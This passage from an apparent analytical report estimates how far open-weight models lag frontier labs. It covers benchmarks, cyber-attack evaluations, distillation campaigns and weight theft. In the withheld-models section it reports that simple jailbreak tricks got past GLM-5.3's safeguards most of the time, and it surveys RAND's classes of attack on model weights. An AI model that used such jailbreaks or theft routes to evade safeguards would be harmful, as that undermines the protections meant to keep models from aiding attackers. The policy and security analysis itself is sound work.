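CAISI weights its five domains equally, but V4 Pro took three mathematics tests and only one test each in hacking and abstract reasoning. It did badly on both single tests, and CAISI had to estimate the hacking score from a subset of the questions. The eight-month figure therefore depends heavily on two results. CAISI's list of tests for GLM-5.2 no longer included the abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, which may partly explain why that model's lag was two months shorter.

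CAISI's scores also differ from official ones. Its ARC-AGI-2 results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points lower, at least partly because it averages the tasks differently. A researcher on the 17-benchmark comparison was reluctant to mix CAISI's figures with official scores for this reason. Scores also depend on the prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for those tests.

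CAISI has an obvious interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate them, and it describes itself as central to efforts to advance American leadership in AI. However, it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. Its estimate of a four-month lag in GLM-5.2's hacking skills also matches the British estimate on short tasks, and an agency that wanted to talk down Chinese models would be unlikely to publish it.

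### Which skills, and on which day

Open-weight models have long been closer to the frontier in knowledge and mathematics than in hacking. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8%, and slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. Knowledge tests may understate the gap, because scores are already near the ceiling. Open-weight models are also weak in vision. In September 2026, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos.

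The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model released, the lag was 93 days. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 in the meantime, the lag grew to about 195 days by early November, then fell to 64 when K3.1 Pro came out.

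The gap looks even smaller when a model is launched. On the day Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is not the index Raschka used. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Six weeks later, the best closed models led K3.1 Pro by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

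The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. The highest ECI score rose by 9 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. It then rose by another 15 points in less than seven months, to the 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported for Claude Fable 5.2. Unless a change in the scale explains the faster rise, a three-month lag meant a gap of about 3 points at the earlier pace and means a gap of about 7 now.

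The lag also depends on which open-weight models someone is willing to use. The best American one in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, so the lag is almost twice as long for an agency that won't run Chinese models.

### Kimi K3

Good-faith measurements of the same model can differ widely, as they do for Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The newsletter Interconnects reported that K3 ranked second on the index run by the testing firm Vals AI and third on Artificial Analysis's, and expected it to bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1.

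A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published their joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. One, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each step, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine (arbitrary code execution).

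K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable closed models.

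The completed attacks alone are weak evidence of how large the difference is, because the samples are small. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is better evidence. The result for arbitrary code execution is too, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would have only about a 1% chance of failing all 41 times. But all 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, and the network had no defenders or alarms. The way Moonshot hosted K3 also limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

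Whether K3 has caught up depends on the threshold. An open-weight model completed The Last Ones in July 2026, but K3 was far from completing the attack in most of its attempts. The popular rankings don't show either result. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests in the autumn 2026 version of its index, which cover areas such as office work, coding and scientific knowledge, and none specialises in hacking.

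The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven profile could be a side effect of distillation from Claude, whose safeguards block answers about advanced hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The new model was so good at writing attacks that Moonshot weakened it before releasing the weights, by removing cyberattack material from the training. According to The Next Web, this lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above K3's 33%. Moonshot made this improvement over K3 in about three months.

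Moonshot can therefore do more than K3.1 Pro suggests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may already have a better one.

### Withheld models

Leading labs also have models that the public can't use, and most published estimates of the lag exclude them. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with these private models, in which case the true lags are longer.

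In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. CAISI's July assessment included Mythos Preview, allowing a rare direct comparison with public models. On ExploitBench, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best public model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including the withheld model therefore widens the gap from 19 percentage points to 36. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, however, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview, so including it wouldn't widen the gap there.

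An open-weight model took about five months to roughly match Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures support the comparison. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, just below the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview with a slightly different setup. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which scored 78%. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations.

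For a criminal, the lag can be zero. The public can use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards are meant to prevent its use in attacks. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, simple tricks never got past the safeguards on Claude models but worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 may well have been the first model of its strength that many attackers could use, even though defenders had had a better one for months. When CAISI and UK AISI switch off the safeguards on American models before testing them, they measure how far open-weight models trail what the American models can do without safeguards, which is more than the public can get from them.

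The gap between public and internal models may have grown since. Axios reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, the public frontier would stop moving and open-weight models would soon catch up with it. The measured lag would then shrink towards zero even as open-weight models fell further behind the labs' internal models.

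## How much capability can be copied by distillation?

A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers can probably reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute than it would otherwise need. In narrow skills, such as competition mathematics, the reduction can be far larger. How much of China's recent progress came from distillation is disputed, and most of the evidence comes from American companies and officials with a stake in the answer.

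### Two ways to learn from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token i a score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and scores "Canberra" at 6, "Sydney" at 3 and "Paris" at 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes it much easier to see that the model ranks Sydney above Paris.

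In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small "student" network to match the softened probabilities of a large "teacher". The student minimises

L = α · T² · H(p_teacher(T), p_student(T)) + (1 − α) · H(y, p_student(1))

where H(a, b) = −Σ_i a_i log b_i, which for any given a is smallest when b equals a. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities and the second towards the correct answer y, with α setting the balance. The factor T² is there because a higher temperature weakens the first term's pull.

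On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and a small network with ordinary training made 146. When trained on the teacher's probabilities at T = 20, the small network made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to predict "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could do this because the teacher's probabilities indicated how much each of the other digits resembled a 3.

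This method requires the teacher's full list of probabilities. A company can use it to shrink its own model, and anyone can use it with an open-weight teacher. A closed model's customers cannot, as Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because the service doesn't give them the necessary information. All they can do is collect the text that the teacher writes and train the student to predict it, minimising

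L = −Σ_t log p_student(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_1, x_2 and so on are the teacher's tokens. Given unlimited text, a large enough student would learn the same probabilities, but each token is only a single draw from them. One answer of "Canberra" contains no information about how the teacher rates Sydney. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this, but most people now call it distillation.

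Customers can also have a closed model grade the student model's answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) counts this as distillation too.

### From style to reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT by training on its output mostly reproduced its style and little of its knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Crowd workers rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the training closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training text covered heavily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

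Reasoning models produce more useful training text for student models because they write out their working at length, including false starts and checks. A student model can learn each step from this text instead of having to infer the steps from final answers.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it released R1. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, and used no reinforcement learning. Four of the students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compared their scores with R1's on AIME (hard competition mathematics), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science):

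| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Going from 32 to 14 billion parameters lowers scores by three points or less on each test. Below that, scores fall quickly, except on MATH. The smallest student scores 44 points lower than the largest on AIME, and on GPQA it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its high MATH score is partly due to Alibaba's work, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that specialised in mathematics. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep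 the same broad set of abilities.

R1 is also larger than it appears from the table. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth of R1's full size, though it does nearly as much arithmetic per token.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much more a model learns from worked solutions than from answers alone. Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on output from cheaper models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions. Worked solutions added less on the harder MATH problems, where the score rose from 1% to 11% with answers alone and to between 12% and 16% with worked solutions.

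Meta reported about 78% on GSM8K for its own instruction-trained version of the same small model, so the student's jump on that test probably came from learning to use ability it mostly had already. The small gain on MATH suggests that a three-billion-parameter model cannot learn much more than that from worked solutions alone.

### Why trial and error may still be needed

A student model trained only on a teacher's solutions learns only from situations that the teacher got into. When the student makes a mistake, such as misreading an error message halfway through a programming task, it may have no example of how to recover. Reinforcement learning fills this gap because the student learns from its own attempts. Lambert notes that most of the compute in this kind of training goes on generating those attempts, and another model can't generate them for the student. A distiller therefore still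 needs chips, practice tasks and a way to check results.

Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model fails every time. A modest number of teacher solutions might raise the model's success rate on a hard type of problem from zero to a few per cent, and reinforcement learning can then raise it further. The teacher's solutions are helpful at this stage but not necessary, since R1-Zero learned to reason without them.

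Distillation can improve a small model more than reinforcement learning does. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA. The version trained on R1's output scored 72.6% and 62.1%. But DeepSeek had to train R1 first, and it expected that further advances would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

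Student models can sometimes outperform their teachers. Lambert's example is Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus.

### How much compute distillation saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that distillation might let a follower get very close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but doubted that the reduction is as large as tenfold. It called the evidence patchy.

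Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the distilled Qwen models' GPQA score, and orders of magnitude more to match their MATH score. Epoch AI found it suspicious that the two tests gave such different results, and thinks distilled models may be especially prone to doing well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

For a broader comparison, Epoch AI used Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. The remaining example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although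 the mini models are worse at recalling facts. These comparisons are in training tokens and parameters, neither of which converts neatly into compute.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) counts FLOP directly, for students trained to match a teacher's full probabilities. The teacher was an eight-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss open model. Its 1.5-billion-parameter student took 0.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, whereas two ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters took 1.7 × 10²² and 5.6 × 10²². Running the teacher to obtain its probabilities took another 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers spread over three students. With only one student, the total would have been 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than one of the two ordinary models took. Training the teacher had taken a further 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so distillation saves compute mainly for developers who don't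 have to supply the teacher's compute themselves.

With g at 3.6, the formula log R / log g from Pilz and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how long a follower trails the leader. Without distillation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about 22 months. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the lag falls to about 11 months. Distillation alone would have to make compute go about 6.5 times as far to cut the lag to four months, the recent average for open-weight models. That is at the high end of what Epoch AI considers plausible, so distillation could explain much of followers' surprisingly short lag but probably not all of it. These figures are only a guide, because the 3.6 comes partly from image recognition.

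### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

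The alleged scale of distillation grew during the year. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* later put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

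| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

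These numbers measure traffic, and some of it produced little or no new training text. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

On 8 September the US government made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".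 It calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

The companies have said little in public. None of the three had replied to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. None of the six firms in the advisory responded to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). According to the news site The Slop, DeepSeek had said earlier that V3's training data came from web crawling and that it had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models.

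China's Ministry of Commerce has replied on their behalf. In July, it rejected the accusations as lacking any actual evidence and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, it called the advisory groundless and distillation "a common practice", as reported in KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The claim that distillation is common has support from Elon Musk, who acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and, according to Sokhansanj, testified that AI companies generally distil one another.

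### Do the dates fit?

Part of the advisory's case against DeepSeek is impossible as written because the dates conflict. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the 12, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" (if that means GPT-4o mini) were available by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives.

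The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing new versions of V3 until the end of that year. But the advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, so the criticism can be right only if the distillation happened before that model's release, and most of the listed models can't have supplied data for it by then.

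The advisory accuses Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company also pointed to a lack of evidence.

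Xia's timeline leaves out an earlier release. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government made it withdraw the model on 12 June, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Moonshot could therefore have had access for a few days in June and about two weeks in July. That is far too little time to build a model of K3's size from Fable's output, but it could be enough to collect text for the last stage of training. The advisory may be right that Moonshot used Fable data, but most of K3's ability must have come from something else.

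### How much do Chinese companies depend on it?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Such campaigns are good evidence that the companies find distillation worthwhile, but weaker evidence that they need it, since a company may distil on a large scale even if doing so saves only a modest amount of time.

Others partly share the agencies' view. An article in Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It published no figures with the second claim. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies and advocates export controls on chips, which the claim supports.

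After the February disclosure, Lambert wrote that distillation was useful but not crucial. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough for a meaningful improvement in the later stages of training. But turning this text into a better model is a research problem, because output from a good teacher sometimes makes a student worse. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, whose developers relied on synthetic data, and so has a stake in the question.

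Lambert thinks distillation appeals to Chinese companies mainly because it substitutes for chips they can't buy. A company with more money than hardware can pay by the token for a closed model's answers, which are computed on the provider's chips. If Lambert is right, distillation helps followers more than leaders, which is what Epoch AI's test for closing the gap requires.

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the agencies. Sokhansanj observes that it had the fewest exchanges of the three companies in February, yet its models are among China's best. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges, but they took place in July, too late to have contributed to V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April. However, Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects, and only on its own models.

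Lambert may have gone too far in dismissing DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion. But Anthropic said some of the exchanges involved grading or rewriting politically sensitive answers. Those are probably much shorter than worked solutions and would teach a model less about reasoning.

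Without American models to distil, Chinese companies could hire mathematicians, programmers and doctors to write worked solutions, as American laboratories already do at great expense. They could also have their own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts. Both methods would require more money or compute than distillation, and how much distillation matters depends on the size of that difference.

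### What would happen if access ended?

In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as methods for detecting and limiting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This can be tested by seeing how much further behind a company falls when it can no longer distil. By the same rough formula as before, it would fall about ten months further behind if distillation had given it a threefold saving in compute, but less than two months if distillation had been worth only a fifth more compute.

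No one has cut off access completely enough to find out. Closed developers look for suspicious patterns of use, ban accounts, check some customers' identities and share information with each other. They also hide or summarise their models' reasoning. *The Distillation Game* suggests that summarising helps only partly, since student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still learned something. The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

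Banning accounts also doesn't stop followers from buying saved conversations from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation is close to impossible while companies sell access to their best models through APIs. Withholding a model from the public protects it much better, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its withheld Mythos models. Still, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview within about five months, so followers can soon match even a withheld model.

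The development of GLM-5.3 also shows why a partial cut-off is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Z.ai first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to another American laboratory's best model. If that account is right, Z.ai still relied on a teacher model, but no single company could have stopped the distillation.

Moonshot's progress somewhat supports Lambert's side. If K3 was weak at hacking because it had learned heavily from Claude, Moonshot overcame that weakness within three months in K3.1 Pro, which has the same base model. The extra reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the improvement, although Moonshot might have found a less restricted teacher model.

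A gap that widened after a full cut-off would not immediately show how much followers had relied on distillation, because they could keep using text they had already collected, and a shortage of chips would widen the gap too. It would be more informative to check whether followers fell behind mainly in the skills they could no longer copy. Researchers could also test the effect directly by training one of two copies of a base model on a closed model's output, giving both the same reinforcement learning, and comparing them on private tests. The closest experiment so far is DeepSeek's comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that model is far smaller than K3. Sokhansanj has proposed that CAISI study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities.

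## What would stolen weights change?

A follower that stole a closed model's weights would immediately catch up with the leader. If it could only run the model, its lag would then grow back to its original length in about as many months as it had been behind. No such theft is publicly known, but the best-equipped states could probably carry one out.

### What a thief gets and still lacks

Unlike a company that distils a model, someone who steals the weights has the whole model without a training run, and can remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, says the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run it. The report estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 for a billion. By comparison,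 training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

Thieves can also steal models that nobody outside the company can query. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which was stronger than its public models and which it had no plan to release. Withholding such a model prevents outsiders from distilling it, but someone might still break into the servers that store its weights.

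Using a withheld model without permission is much less serious than having its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

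A thief with few chips can still do harm, but can't offer the model to millions of customers. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because OpenAI has far more chips and lower costs. The thief could reduce the number of chips needed by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one. This would work better than distilling a model available only through a closed service, because the thief could use the stolen model's full output probabilities.

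Weights also contain little information about the data and methods used to make them, so the thief couldn't easily build the model's successor. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's research secrets too. Those secrets could be worth more than the weights in the long run, since they would help with every later model.

### How long the advantage would last

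Suppose a follower is eight months behind and steals the leader's best model today. Let p be the follower's pace of progress divided by the leader's. After t months, the stolen model is t months behind the frontier, while the follower's own best model is 8 + (1 − p)·t months behind. The follower uses whichever is better, so

lag = min(t, 8 + (1 − p)·t)

If the follower and the leader progress at the same pace, the lag is zero on the day of the theft, grows to four months by month four, and returns to eight months by month eight. By then the follower's own model is as good as the stolen one. In general this takes 8/p months, where p is the follower's pace relative to the leader's, so a follower moving 25% faster than the leader would get only 6.4 months of use from the theft.

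| Follower's situation | Lag at once | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace, no theft | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader's pace, theft | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half the leader's pace, no theft | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Half the leader's pace, theft | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Half the leader's pace, theft, and further training of the stolen model | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

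The last row assumes that the follower improves the stolen model at half the leader's pace. Moonshot's quick improvement of Kimi K3 on the same base model suggests that this may be realistic for a while. It becomes less realistic once the leader moves to a new base model, because the follower would need its own chips and methods to match it.

Theft is worth much more to a follower that is far behind. If a follower L months behind advances at the leader's pace, stolen weights put it L months ahead of where it would otherwise be on the first day. That gain shrinks steadily to zero over L months as the follower's own models catch up with the stolen one, so it averages L/2 and totals L²/2. The total is 32 for a follower eight months behind but only 4.5 for one three months behind, roughly the position of the best open-weight model in December 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research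 agenda, warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That could be true for a country with no strong laboratory of its own, but China's leading companies don't seem to be years behind.

Stealing a withheld model would give the thief more time. If the model is four months ahead of the best public one, a follower eight months behind the public frontier would jump to four months ahead. If the frontier kept advancing at the same pace, the follower would take a year to fall back to eight months behind.

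Theft changes the result most if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research. Banerjee thinks this is the main reason to steal an unreleased model, and gives the example of one that makes AI research five times as fast. The leader has the same model, so stealing it wouldn't by itself let the thief overtake, but it could stop the thief from falling further behind.

Suppose AI makes the leader's research run five times as fast as the follower's, and the follower is eight months behind. Without a theft, p is 0.2 and the lag grows to 17.6 months after a year. If the follower steals the model and has enough chips to get the full speed-up, p rises to 1 and the lag stays at eight months. If it has only enough chips to double its research speed, p is 0.4. After a year, its best model is still the stolen one, which is by then 12 months behind the leader. A shortage of inference compute therefore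 matters even if the follower never sells access to the stolen model.

### Who could steal a model?

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. They sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and defined a security level for each.

| Class of attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Level needed to stop most attempts |
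|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or an employee's access | SL3 |
| Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

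"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, from exploiting outdated software to compromising suppliers, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Distillation is included because the list covers imitating a model as well as stealing it. A defender has to consider every kind of attack, since a single weakness is often enough for one to succeed.

For each kind of attack, the experts estimated how likely one operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, since reaching them may take several different attacks. They gave bribery a 60% to 80% chance for the criminal class and over 80% for the most capable states. Nine kinds of attack, such as placing an agent on the staff, got the lowest score for criminals and insiders but a higher one for states.

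The experts disagreed most about what states can do, and the scores are rough averages of their opinions. Even a low score can mean a high overall risk if a state keeps trying. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and suggested that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. The size of the weights makes them harder to steal, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that compression can weaken this protection. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for reaching the highest security level.

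### How secure are the laboratories?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos Preview breach, estimates that the leading laboratories are at about SL3, which means they could stop most criminals but not a determined state. It places a few of Anthropic's measures closer to SL4.

Anthropic describes its own security in similar terms. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but declines to guarantee any particular level of security. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's August risk report covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that use new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic stated in the report that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently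 stop the excluded attackers. Since RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, Anthropic may not fully meet even that level.

Less is known about the other companies. In an undated review of their plans, the blog AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI's sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 as its models become more capable, but the review found no details that would make the plan credible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outsiders have no reliable way to check developers' security claims, so all these ratings are informed guesses.

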